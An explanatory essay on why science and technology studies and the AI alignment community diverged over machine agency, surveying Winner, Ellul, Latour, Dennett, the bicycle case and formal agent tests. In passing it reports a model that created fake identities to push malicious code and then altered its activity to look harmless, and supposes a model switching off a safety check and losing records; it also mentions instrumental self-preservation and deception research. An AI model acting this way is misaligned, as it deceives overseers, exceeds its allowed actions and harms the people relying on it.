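# Why science and technology studies and media studies diverged from the AI alignment community on machine agency

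## Who are the two communities, and what does each mean by an agent?

Machine agency is the capacity of a machine to act rather than merely serve as a tool. Two groups of scholars have written about it at length but have rarely read each other's work. Scholars in science and technology studies (STS), which examines how people make and use science and technology, took up the subject in the 1970s, along with scholars in media studies and the philosophy of technology. They debated whether technology can escape human control, and most of them came to distrust any account in which machines drive events. The AI alignment community formed in the early 2000s. Its members work on making advanced AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and most of them think failure could be catastrophic. They argue that such systems could come to pursue their own goals against human interests.

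The two groups mean different things by "agent", and this difference causes much, but not all, of their dispute.

### The fields

STS draws sociologists, historians, philosophers and anthropologists. A typical study follows one technology, such as a bicycle or a missile guidance system, through disputes among the people who designed, sold and used it. The field's main association, the Society for Social Studies of Science (4S), dates from 1975. A European association followed in 1981, according to the sociologist Clarke (2016). Much of the work is published in books, and the rest in journals such as *Social Studies of Science*, which began in 1971, and *Science, Technology, & Human Values*, the official journal of 4S.

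Media studies, short for media and communication research, organised earlier, and its International Communication Association dates from 1950. It first studied newspapers, broadcasting and their audiences. In the 1990s some researchers began to study how people respond to computers themselves, and that work now has its own journal, *Human-Machine Communication*, alongside general ones such as *New Media & Society*. The philosophy of technology asks what technology is and what it does to human life. Its questions are much older than the Society for Philosophy and Technology, which dates from 1976 and publishes the journal *Techné*. People often work in more than one of these fields. Langdon Winner, a political theorist, belongs to at least two of the three.

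The alignment community began on the margins of academia. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) in 2000, and Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. The websites LessWrong and the Alignment Forum came later, followed by safety teams inside the AI companies. Members publish blog posts, preprints, company reports and machine-learning conference papers, but seldom journal articles that an STS scholar would come across.

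"AI safety" is the wider label. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) use it to cover theory about aligning future systems, tests for dangerous capabilities, attempts to understand how models work internally, and proposals for governance. They also find that safety researchers tend to describe their goal as averting catastrophe from future systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini regret this and think any work that aims to reduce harm from AI belongs in the field, including work on bias and privacy.

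Work on bias and privacy is usually called AI ethics, which overlaps with STS but is a distinct field. AI ethics researchers borrow from STS. For example, *Do Datasets Have Politics?*, a 2021 paper by Morgan Scheuerman and colleagues, takes its title from an essay by Winner. But a computer scientist who measures how a face-recognition system's error rate varies with skin tone may never have read an STS journal, and most STS scholars don't study AI.

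All these fields are internally divided. STS scholars disagree about whether objects can act at all, and alignment researchers disagree about what would count as an agent. Any claim about what "STS holds" is therefore true of most STS scholars at best.

The main works, in order:

- 1954: Jacques Ellul, *La Technique*
- 1960: Norbert Wiener, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*
- 1965: I. J. Good, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*
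- 1976: Joseph Weizenbaum, *Computer Power and Human Reason*
- 1977: Langdon Winner, *Autonomous Technology*
- 1981: Dennett, *True Believers*
- 1984: Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker, *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*
- 1987: Lucy Suchman, *Plans and Situated Actions*
- 1988: Latour and Johnson, *Mixing Humans with Non-Humans*
- 1996: Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, *The Media Equation*
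- 2008: Stephen Omohundro, *The Basic AI Drives*
- 2014: Nick Bostrom, *Superintelligence*
- 2021: Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*
- 2022: Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, *Discovering Agents*
- 2025: Timaite and Castelle, *Agents without Agency*
- 2026: Fourie, *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*

### Three machines

The meanings of "agent" are easier to tell apart with three machines as examples: a door closer, a thermostat and an AI model working on a long software task.

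The door closer example comes from the French sociologist Bruno Latour. His *Where Are the Missing Masses?* (1992) describes a note he saw on a door in Paris one freezing February day, with a request to keep the door closed because the "groom", a French trade name for an automatic door closer, was on strike. He most admires the kind that combines a spring with a hydraulic piston. It stores some of the energy of whoever pushes the door open and releases it slowly. The thermostat is the ordinary household kind, which switches on a boiler when the room gets too cold.

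Someone asks a large language model with access to a computer to build or repair software. The model writes code, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again, with nobody watching each step. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates such models by how long a person would need for the same work. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a person takes to complete the software tasks that the model solves with 50% probability. The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model runs.

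In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about twelve hours. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came in November. By then the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). They did worse on work that called for judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

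### Four senses of agency

Technology beyond human control is the oldest of the four senses. Winner calls it autonomous technology, and the term covers every claim that technology has escaped human control, whether or not any machine has a mind. What is out of control is normally large, such as an industry or a whole technical order. A door closer hardly qualifies, since anyone can hold the door open with a foot, and a thermostat has an off switch. An operator can usually stop a single run of an AI model. But the competition among companies to build better models would count as autonomous technology if nobody could halt it, and that could be the case even if every model did exactly what its user asked.

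Latour's door closer illustrates a much weaker idea, that an actor is anything that makes a difference to what happens. This is how actor-network theory (ANT), which he developed with Michel Callon and John Law, uses the term. His test for what an object does is to imagine what people or other objects would have to do if it were absent. Without the closer, every visitor would have to remember to shut the door, or the building would have to pay a porter. The closer also keeps some people out, because opening the door against the piston takes some strength; Latour remarks that neither his little nephews nor his grandmother could get in unaided. The thermostat passes the test too, since someone would otherwise have to switch the boiler on, and so does the AI model, which stands in for a week of a programmer's work. Almost everything passes, which suited Latour because he wanted sociologists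 to notice objects at all, but it means that the test does not distinguish the closer from the model.

Timaite and Castelle, two social researchers at the University of Warwick, think ANT leaves out power and accountability. They also see agency as a status that people give to someone or something in a social setting, not as something inside a machine. This may be called attributed agency. It depends on whether others hold the thing answerable, that is, whether they praise or blame it, grant it a right to act, and expect it to meet duties. Observers can differ, and Timaite and Castelle cite an experiment in which some people who talked with a chatbot saw it as an agent and others did not.

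Whoever wrote the note in Paris gave the door closer this status as a joke, though Latour insists that the note was accurate. People don't hold a thermostat answerable unless they are annoyed. The AI model is harder to classify, because its users delegate work to it, argue with it and ask it to explain itself. Timaite and Castelle doubt that this amounts to the full status, and they ask whether anyone would give an AI agent a gift and expect one in return.

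In the alignment community, an agent is a goal-directed system, one that chooses actions because they lead to some outcome and changes course when something gets in the way. The instrumental convergence argument, that agents with very different goals would share intermediate aims such as staying in operation, relies on this meaning. Kenton and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, turned the idea into a formal test. Under their test, an agent is roughly a system that would adapt its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions affected the world differently.

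Their example is a mouse on the middle one of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intended with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it heads left, the chance is 0.3. If the probability that the cheese is on the right drops to 0.1, the two figures swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change will head left. By contrast, a rock that happens to block a pipe does not change if the pipe is widened.

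Like the rock, the door closer fails the test. If the door were rehung so that the piston pushed it open, the closer would hold it open. Kenton and colleagues themselves discuss the thermostat and conclude that an existing one is not an agent, because it would carry on as before if the heater were rebuilt to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. For most systems that learn by trial and reward, they likewise conclude that the training process is an agent and that the finished policy, which no longer learns, generally is not.

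A model on a long software task does not fit that verdict neatly. Its weights, the numbers that training produced, stay the same while it works, but its plan changes. If a command stops working, the model reads the error and tries a different one. Fourie recounts a more alarming case of adjusting to an obstacle, which the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed. During a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model looked up the maintainers of some software, created several fake identities and tried to talk one of them into approving malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless.

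Computer scientists have not agreed on a threshold for agency either. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) sets three conditions, which exclude a basic chatbot: a system must have lasting and measurable effects on its surroundings, pursue goals through multi-step planning, and keep a model of those surroundings between interactions.

### The intentional stance

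Defining agency as goal-directed raises the question of how anyone can tell whether a machine chooses for the sake of an outcome or only appears to. The usual philosophical support for this definition comes from the American philosopher Daniel Dennett.

Dennett distinguishes three ways to predict what a thing will do. The first is to work from its physical make-up. The second is to assume that it works as designed, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without opening the case. The third, which Dennett calls the intentional stance, is to treat it as a rational agent. This means working out what it ought to believe and want, given its place in the world, and predicting that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. The strategy works on people nearly all the time. It also works on a chess computer: you can predict that it won't take your knight, because it "knows"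 that it would then lose a rook. Dennett concludes that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the fullest sense.

Dennett considers the obvious objection that the intentional stance works on anything. We could suppose that the lectern in his lecture room believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it stays put. He answers that the stance adds nothing here, because everyone already knew what the lectern would do. With people, animals and computers, it is often the only practical way to predict their behaviour.

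Dennett also imagines Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone. He thinks they would still miss something real if they left beliefs out of their account of humans. Countless different finger movements and vocal vibrations amount to ordering 500 shares of General Motors, and any of them would have much the same effect on the market.

The thermostat is his "degenerate" case. It has at most half a dozen beliefs, and they are not clearly about heat, since the same mechanism attached to a tank would regulate the water level. But suppose engineers gave it eyes to spot shivering people, some facts about geography, and the job of choosing and buying the fuel. The more they added, the harder it would be to use the device for any other job, and at some point we would have to say it has beliefs about heat and about this room. The difference is one of degree, and a model that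 works from documentation, test results and messages from colleagues is much further up that scale.

*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* adds that talk of goals is useful when it unites behaviour that no single mechanism unites. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many cues, and no one chemical explanation covers all and only those cases. A thermostat has one trigger and one switch, so an account of its mechanism is complete. A model that gets round a failed test in several unrelated ways looks more like the animal.

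Papers disagree about what success with Dennett's intentional stance proves. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) treats the usefulness of ascribing agency to AI systems as good evidence that they really are agents. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the stance as a practical strategy that implies nothing about what the system is. On the technical side, *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) takes Dennett to mean that no observer-independent truth exists about whether a system is a goal-directed agent. Dennett's 1981 text gives most support to the first, realist reading. He writes that adopting the stance is a free choice, but that the facts about its success or failure are "perfectly objective".

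In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), Abel, Barreto and colleagues treat agency as less objective than that. Most of them are also at Google DeepMind, and one, Jonathan Richens, had worked on *Discovering Agents*. They argue that before calling a thermostat an agent, one must decide where its boundary lies, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful and which changes count as adaptation. Even a broken thermostat stuck at 20° could have the goal of setting the room to 20°. They conclude that any measurement of agency is relative to a chosen frame.

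This brings some AI researchers close to Timaite and Castelle, but the researchers treat agency as a frame, an analyst's convention for measurement, while Timaite and Castelle treat it as an attribution, a social fact about who holds whom to account. The LessWrong post *Grokking the Intentional Stance* is blunter and advises readers to stop talking about whether AI systems will "be agents".

### Where people still disagree

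Suppose a model spends several days moving a company's payment records to a new database and switches off a safety check that kept stopping it, and some records are lost. A sociologist says the machine has no agency, because the company chose to use it, managers chose to treat it as a colleague, and they must answer for the loss. An alignment researcher says it clearly has agency, because the check blocked its path and it found a way around. They can agree on all the facts, because by agency the sociologist means status and answerability, while the researcher means how the system behaves when something obstructs it. A follower of Latour could add that the safety check was also an actor, and a reader of Winner could ask whether the company was still free to do without such models, without contradicting either of them.

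Some disagreements remain even after the terms are clarified. Timaite and Castelle call it incoherent to view agency as a property of an individual model, and they quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, for whom agency "is not a quantity that can be measured". This is hard to reconcile with the test that Kenton and colleagues propose, an experiment whose result doesn't depend on whether anyone holds the system answerable. The result does depend on where researchers draw the system's boundary and which variables they choose to model, so the relational critics are partly right, but they claim more than this supports.

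Critics also object to some of the evidence for deception in language models. Researchers looking for deception have sometimes given the model a goal in its instructions, and the critics argue that this supplied the agency the researchers then found. Better experiments could answer this objection, since it concerns experimental design.

Philosophers also dispute whether a machine's goals are ever its own. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) distinguishes intentional states that have meaning for the subject who has them from "derived" intentionality, which users and interpreters attribute to a system from outside. Moral responsibility, on that account, requires reasons, commitments and the ability to attribute actions to oneself. Enactivists instead ground agency in the way living things maintain themselves. Fourie notes that two of them, Barandiaran and Almendros, conclude that current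 language models are not agents. Defining terms will not settle this dispute. It probably matters more for blame than for safety, since a system can disable a safety check even if all its goals are derived.

Fourie separates legal agency from moral agency and points to the corporation, which owns property, enters contracts, and sues in its own name. Legislators could in principle give an AI system some legal standing without first deciding whether it is a moral agent. Timaite and Castelle expect companies to welcome such standing as a way to shift liability onto their products, a practice they call "agency washing".

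## What did writers in the 1970s mean by technology out of control?

The phrase "autonomous technology" comes from Langdon Winner, but he took the idea from a 1954 French book by Jacques Ellul, a sociologist and lay theologian who taught at the University of Bordeaux. The English translation, *The Technological Society*, appeared in 1964.

### Ellul and Mumford

Ellul wrote about "technique", by which he meant all the methods, in every field of human activity, that people have worked out rationally and that are the most efficient of their time. An assembly line is technique, but so are an opinion poll, an advertising campaign and a national economic plan.

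Ellul's claim that technique had become autonomous is mainly an argument about choice. He argues that once a society accepts efficiency as the test and can measure it, the measurement determines which method is used, even though people believe they are choosing. An engineer drops one process for another because the second scores better, and Ellul says a machine could have made the same selection. People still want things and make decisions at every step, but he thinks their decisions no longer affect the outcome. He concludes that "there can be no human autonomy in the face of technical autonomy."

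Ellul says that people abandon a method when it proves less efficient "from another point of view", but his argument leaves out that somebody has to choose the point of view. A factory can be efficient in its use of labour, fuel or land, and no measurement shows which of these matters most.

The American historian and critic Lewis Mumford had a similar worry about what he called the "megamachine", a huge organisation whose working parts are mostly people, ranked and drilled under a central command. He traced the first ones to the building of the Egyptian pyramids and saw modern ones in the armed forces and the bureaucracies and industries around them. In *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics* (1964) he wrote that powerful but unstable technologies built around a central system had existed since Neolithic times alongside weaker, more durable ones built around people. He was less fatalistic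 than Ellul and thought a return to the human-centred kind was possible, though it would take something like a religious conversion.

### Winner's starting point

In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner (1977) traces his interest in the subject to a speech he heard at Berkeley in December 1964. A student leader urged the crowd to put their bodies upon the gears of "the machine", meaning the University of California, and make it stop.

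In the book, Winner collects claims that technology is out of human control and asks how much truth they contain. He admits at once that the idea is, at least on the surface, "patently bizarre", but he is puzzled that so many level-headed people believed it. The physicist Werner Heisenberg, for example, had compared the spread of technical civilisation to a biological process that had gone far beyond human control, and the economist John Kenneth Galbraith had warned that people were becoming servants of the machine they had built to serve them.

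Winner also saw how people could abuse the idea of runaway technology. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, had offered it as a partial excuse for Nazi crimes. The economist Seymour Melman objected that people may be captives, but only of other people, and that saying a weapons system has a grip on humanity makes it harder to do anything about that system. Winner grants that such criticisms make a great deal of sense and that his approach is one-sided, but he continues with it because he thinks the usual ways of discussing politics and technology miss something.

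He thinks their omissions come from an old picture of tools as slaves. Aristotle classed slaves as living instruments and remarked that masters would need none if shuttles could weave by themselves. Francis Bacon hoped that ambitious men would conquer nature instead of one another. In this picture, control runs only from master to slave, and political ideas such as participation and consent play no part.

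Winner disputes the beliefs that people understand the technology they have made, that they control it, and that it is neutral, so that any good or harm depends on the user. He argues that most people understand very little of the technology they rely on, and that specialists know little outside their own segment. Weapons programmes, motorways and power networks appear to grow by a momentum of their own. Tools also favour some ends over others, since nobody would call the machinery of the industrial age neutral towards the ideals of medieval society. He adds Hegel's point that a master who depends on a slave for everything is not really independent, even if the slave never rebels.

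The first objection is hard to deny. The second needs more support, because a network can appear to grow by itself when in fact its owners are expanding it. Most of the book is an attempt to explain why networks appear to grow by themselves.

### Drift and the technological imperative

Winner proposes "technological drift" as an alternative to strong technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and drives social change. He doubts that technology follows any such logic. In technological drift, many technologies, each developed for narrow reasons, interact in ways that no person or institution foresaw. People still use and control each device, but nobody controls their combined effects.

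He takes a small-scale example from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto, who studied the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in northern Finland. In the 1960s a schoolteacher brought a snowmobile to the district for fishing trips, and the herders soon replaced their skis and sleds with snowmobiles. They could now round up the reindeer in a single fast operation, so they gave up the winter herding that had kept the animals used to people, and the reindeer went wild. Fewer calves were born, possibly because the mechanised roundups strained pregnant females. Families needed cash for machines and fuel, and many had to sell their animals and leave herding altogether. A society of near equals quickly became unequal. The herders had chosen the snowmobile deliberately and for good reasons, without choosing any of these consequences.

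Drift is a problem for democratic theory. In the standard American account, people see that something threatens their interests, organise and bargain. Winner points out that when a technology is changing quickly, they may not realise their interests were at stake until they have already lost. He also thinks "unintended consequences" is too kind a phrase. Nobody could have foreseen some of the consequences, but rising noise in cities was predictable, and nobody planned to prevent it. Modern societies expect new technology to do more than its inventors intended, and they regard these additional effects as progress.

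Drift is a modest claim about control. It doesn't require a machine with a will, and the snowmobile case makes it believable, but it doesn't predict where a society will drift. The "technological imperative" is more specific. A technology works only under certain conditions, and whoever wants it to work has to supply them. Cars need roads, fuel, repair shops and factories, and each of these has needs of its own. Hearts became scarce only once surgeons could transplant them. Winner insists that there is nothing occult about this, and compares having a technology to having a child, since one decision commits you to a long series of others. Once people depend on electricity for daily life, "we must build more power stations" becomes a moral demand, and anyone who questions it looks malicious or mad.

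### Reverse adaptation

The Sámi herders kept their original purpose, herding reindeer, and the results surprised them. In what Winner calls reverse adaptation, people instead change their purposes to suit the means they have. One of his examples is school testing. Computers could score multiple-choice answers but not essays, so American pupils practised multiple-choice questions. Teachers warned the College Board, which ran the main university entrance tests, that schools would stop valuing writing unless the tests required it.

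The argument about large technical systems starts with the fact that their parts depend on one another. One failure can stop a whole system, as in the blackout that hit the East Coast of the United States in 1965. Its managers therefore try to control whatever the system depends on, and they plan years ahead. But the system's purposes also come from outside, from customers, voters and legislators, who may change their minds. This uncertainty gives the managers a reason to control the purposes too.

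Winner lists five forms this can take. A large system:

1. **controls its markets.** A firm may buy up its suppliers or outlets, use its size to dictate prices, or sign long-term contracts. Winner takes all three methods from Galbraith.
2. **controls or strongly influences the political bodies that nominally regulate it.** Railways, oil companies and public utilities have all done this, though he thinks the best examples are public agencies such as the Army Corps of Engineers.
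3. **seeks a new "mission" to match its capabilities** when its original purpose has run out.
4. **creates or manipulates the needs it serves,** mainly through advertising and product design.
5. **discovers or creates a crisis that justifies its expansion,** usually a threat or a shortage.

NASA is Winner's example of an organisation in search of a mission. After achieving its goal of putting men on the moon, it proposed a space shuttle, a new type of aircraft, voyages to the planets and colonies on asteroids. The projects had little in common, but Winner heard the same argument for each, that the country must not let the aerospace "team" fall apart. Some organisations combine two of the five methods. Power companies, for example, spent millions advertising luxury appliances that used a lot of electricity while warning the public of an energy crisis.

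Winner does not establish how common these patterns are, though he says they are not universal. His examples are real, but he chose them because they fit his theory. He suggests that one could test the theory by working out how much of the federal budget, or of consumer spending, fits it and how much fits the ordinary view of technology as a tool, but says that such a test is not his purpose.

Melman's objection also applies here. When an oil company lobbies against a pollution law, its executives are pursuing their interests, and the word "system" adds something to that explanation only if different people in the same positions would behave in much the same way. Winner himself asks what the word adds. He often writes as if systems had intentions, but he explains that he uses "system" to mean a large aggregate of people and equipment, "with human beings fully present, acting, and thinking",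 and that the behaviour he describes belongs to the aggregate.

The aims on Winner's list, securing supplies, heading off interference and staying in existence, are close to the intermediate aims in the instrumental convergence argument. In that argument, an agent seeks resources and survival because they help it reach a fixed final goal. In reverse adaptation, the organisation carries on after its original goal has faded or become a nuisance. NASA, for example, still sought to survive after it had reached the moon. Winner therefore sees the danger in what happens once the goal no longer matters, while alignment researchers look for it in the goal itself. His argument also doesn't require a single mind that holds the goal.

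Ellul expected technical organisations to end up under one all-powerful state. Winner disagrees, because organisations that are good at protecting themselves would probably protect themselves from the state too. On his account, a society could lose control to many rival firms and agencies at once. Alignment researchers took up this possibility seriously only decades later.

### Do artefacts have politics?

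Three years later Winner turned from large systems to particular objects. His essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* appeared in *Modern Technology*, a 1980 special issue of the journal *Daedalus*. Some scholars were arguing that only the social forces behind a technology matter. Winner calls this view a useful corrective to technological determinism, but says that if taken literally it implies that technical things don't matter at all. He made the same criticism much more forcefully in 1993, against the social constructivists.

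The essay describes two ways in which an artefact can be political. In the first, its design settles a dispute or fixes who has power over whom, although a different design was possible. The famous example is the roughly two hundred bridges over the parkways of Long Island, New York. Some had as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb, while buses were twelve feet tall. The essay, relying on Robert Caro's biography of Robert Moses, the official who built the bridges, says that Moses kept them low on purpose to make it hard for poor and Black New Yorkers, who mostly travelled by bus, to reach Jones Beach, his showpiece public park.

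The story became one of the best known in the field. The German sociologist Bernward Joerges challenged it in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999). The rules of the time already barred buses and other commercial vehicles from parkways, so Moses did not need low bridges to keep them out. Low bridges were also common on American parkways, and other roads led to the beach. Joerges concluded more generally that a structure's political effect depends on who has the authority to say what it is for, not on its shape.

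This weakens the example more than the argument. Even if Joerges has the facts right, it is easier to repeal a ban on buses than to raise two hundred bridges. The Daedalus essay also has other cases, some of which do not depend on anybody's intentions. Engineers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester that cost more than $50,000, which only large farms could afford. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about four thousand in the early 1960s to about six hundred in 1973, and by the late 1970s an estimated 32,000 jobs had disappeared. Nobody had plotted against the small growers. Buildings and buses that shut out disabled people were likewise mostly the result of neglect rather than malice.

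Artefacts of the second kind are "inherently political", meaning that they require a particular arrangement of power, or at least fit well with one, and no change of design would make much difference. The plainest example is the atom bomb, which any government, however democratic, has to place under a strict chain of command. Nuclear power is a more debatable example. If power companies recycled plutonium as fuel, thieves or terrorists might steal some. That risk would give governments grounds for background checks, informers and wiretaps, and an actual theft might give them grounds for emergency measures under martial law. The essay cites the environmentalist Denis Hayes, who thought that safe reliance on nuclear power might be possible only in a totalitarian state. Hayes went too far, because France has used recycled plutonium in its power stations since the late 1980s and is still a democracy.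 But the French case does not refute Winner's own, more cautious claim that the pressure on civil liberties would grow.

*The Whale and the Reactor* (Winner, 1986) reprinted the essay and called the general failure to ask such questions "technological somnambulism", or sleepwalking. People think about how to make and use things, but seldom about how those things will change the way they live.

### Programs nobody understands

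Computers play a small part in most of this work. The main exception is *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) by Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist and colleague of Winner's who had written ELIZA, an early chatbot. Weizenbaum warned that large organisations had come to depend on programs that nobody understood. Teams of programmers had written them piece by piece and patched them for years, and many of those programmers had since left. Nobody could say what rules the programs followed to reach their results, and nobody dared to alter them much in case they stopped working.

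The mathematician Norbert Wiener had warned in 1960 about machines that act faster than their operators can follow. The programs that worried Weizenbaum, however, had no aims of their own. They were hard to understand because of their size and history, and dangerous because officials relied on them and could blame the computer for the result. In a discussion printed in Daedalus, he distinguished complexity that follows a principle anyone can learn, as in a street map of Manhattan, from complexity that is really incoherence. He attributed incoherence in a society to weak traditions and unstable values, and thought computers were most tempting and did most harm where it existed.

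Winner shows that an organisation can become just as unmanageable without a computer. On 1 August 1914 Kaiser Wilhelm II ordered the German army to mobilise. Later that day he heard that Britain might keep France out of the war, and he told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to stop the advance in the west. Moltke answered that this was impossible, because the plan moved two million men by rail to a timetable that had taken a year to prepare, and without it they would be an armed mob. Winner concedes that some historical evidence suggests the army could have stopped. But the Kaiser did not know that, and he had to take the word of the only people who understood the plan.

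Two passages in the book come close to the alignment community's worry about a single machine. One discusses Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, who had written that a programmer might set up an "evolutionary system" without understanding its limits, and so could not claim full credit for what it did. Winner asks what would stop such a program from "developing a lethal edge", and answers that the programmer certainly would not. But he is concerned there with who would be to blame for the damage, and does not go on to ask how a program might come to cause it.

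The other is the last chapter, on Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*. The creature in the novel learns to speak and read, argues his case and makes threats. He persuades Victor Frankenstein to build him a mate, and promises that the two of them will live far from people. Halfway through the work, Victor realises that she will also be able to reason, and might refuse to keep a bargain made before she existed. He also fears that the pair might have children who endanger the human race, so he tears her apart. Shelley was describing, in some detail in 1818, a fear of artificial agents with aims of their own. Winner retells the story carefully, then reads the creature as a symbol of technology in general, which people have built and released without looking after it.

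## Why did technology scholars turn against determinism?

Winner's case for autonomous technology rested mainly on other people's books and on examples he chose. In the 1980s sociologists and historians began to write detailed histories of single machines, and these persuaded most of the field that technological determinism was wrong. But "determinism" covers at least two claims, that technology develops by its own logic and that it shapes society, and the histories are much more relevant to the first.

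### The bicycle

Many of these histories followed the model of *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), a paper by Trevor Pinch, a British sociologist, and Wiebe Bijker, a Dutch engineer turned sociologist. Pinch and Bijker took their method from the sociology of science, where a rule called symmetry had become popular. Under this rule, sociologists explain true and false beliefs in the same way. Around 1900, for example, physicists reported both X-rays, which exist, and N-rays, which don't. A sociologist following the rule can't say that physicists believed in X-rays because of the evidence and in N-rays because of wishful thinking. Applied to machines, the rule means that a historian can't explain a design's success by saying that it worked better, because the historian has to explain why people agreed that it worked.

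In the 1870s the standard bicycle was the Ordinary, later nicknamed the penny-farthing, whose rider sat above a very large front wheel. By the late 1890s it was the "safety bicycle", which had low wheels, a chain driving the rear wheel, a diamond-shaped frame and air tyres. Pinch and Bijker argue that this change looks like steady progress only in hindsight. In the 1880s several makers sold modified high-wheelers, which people at the time saw as serious rivals to the other designs. Lawson's Bicyclette of 1879, which now looks like the ancestor of the modern bicycle, failed commercially.

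To explain why some designs survived, Pinch and Bijker look for the "relevant social groups", people who share an understanding of what the machine is. Riders of the Ordinary were mostly "young men of means and nerve", who used it for sport. Women formed another group. In 1885 a magazine assured a young woman that riding a bicycle was not in itself sinful, and might be excusable if she had no other way to get to church. There were also anti-cyclists, who threw stones at riders and pushed sticks into their wheels.

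A difficulty becomes a problem only if some group sees it as one. The danger of falling from a high-wheeled bicycle put off women and older men, but it was part of the attraction for young sportsmen, for whom the bicycle was what the social construction of technology literature calls a "macho machine". Pinch and Bijker use the term "interpretative flexibility" because the groups disagreed about what the machine was and whether it worked, as well as whether they liked it. A solution might be a lower wheel, a court ruling, or a change in attitudes towards women wearing trousers.

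The dispute ends in "closure", when the groups come to regard the problem as solved. Sometimes talk is enough to bring this about. The makers of the Facile, a modified high-wheeler, advertised "almost absolute safety", although engineers knew that its height and the rider's forward position were dangerous. Closure can also come from changing the problem that an invention is meant to solve. Dunlop promoted the air tyre as a cure for vibration, but most engineers thought it a monstrosity, the public found it ugly and funny, and sporting cyclists didn't mind vibration. When air tyres were first fitted to a racing bicycle, the crowd laughed until the bicycle outpaced every rival. Soon race officials had to give high-wheelers a considerable head start, and the public and the sporting cyclists accepted the tyre as a way to go faster.

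The race is awkward for the symmetry rule because the air tyre won by being faster, and its speed came from the physical properties of rubber and compressed air. Pinch and Bijker answer that nothing obliged cyclists to care most about speed, or to accept a racetrack as a fair test of it. They are right, and the same objection applies to Ellul. But once cyclists had chosen speed, their preferences did not determine which tyre was faster. Unfortunately, Pinch and Bijker don't explain how the engineers came to accept the air tyre, though engineers were the group most likely to have judged it by its performance.

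Other scholars within the field questioned the method's concepts. In *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* (1993), Paul Rosen doubts that designs settle as neatly as the safety bicycle seemed to, and that the notion of relevant social groups deals adequately with conflicts between those groups.

### Social shaping and momentum

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Judy Wajcman took a milder position in their 1985 collection, *The Social Shaping of Technology*. They put Winner's essay on the politics of artefacts first, which suggests they accepted that artefacts have effects. *Introductory essay*, in the second edition (MacKenzie and Wajcman, 1999), treats determinism's two claims separately.

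MacKenzie and Wajcman grant that determinism's claim about society contains "a partial truth". The historian Lynn White had credited the stirrup with creating feudalism. He argued that it let a rider strike hard without falling off, and that armoured cavalry were so expensive that society had to reorganise to support them. MacKenzie and Wajcman reply that the stirrup had no such effect in Anglo-Saxon England. Among the Franks, it was one cause among several, including a decline in trade that left land as the only reliable source of wealth.

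MacKenzie and Wajcman reject the claim that technology develops independently of society. The best defence of that claim came from the American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, who suggested in 1922 that the steamboat was inevitable once people had boats and steam engines. They pointed out that several inventors had often made the same invention independently. MacKenzie and Wajcman answer that these inventions often turn out to differ in important ways. New technology mostly comes from modifying old technology, but there is always more than one way to modify it. MacKenzie had also argued, in *Knowing Machines* (1996), that regular trends such as Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of components on a microchip, are partly self-fulfilling, because companies plan on the assumption that the trend will continue.

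MacKenzie and Wajcman also had a political reason for opposing determinism. If people think technology changes on its own, they ask how to adapt to it, not how to direct it. In *Critical Constructivism*, the philosopher Andrew Feenberg similarly credits constructivists with freeing the study of technology from supposed "imperatives" that make democratic control look impossible. These political concerns are a good reason to hope that determinism is false, but they aren't evidence that it is, and critics of determinism sometimes confuse the two.

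The historian Thomas Hughes offered the main middle position. The New Atlantis' *Remembering Thomas P. Hughes* counts him as an ally of Pinch and Bijker, with whom he edited the constructivists' landmark 1987 collection. In *Networks of Power* (1983), he compared the growth of electricity supply in Berlin, London and Chicago. Engineers in all three cities could buy much the same equipment, but London had dozens of small suppliers, protected by local politics, while a single company came to dominate Chicago. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) summarises his view that social pressures and what was technically possible together shaped the result.

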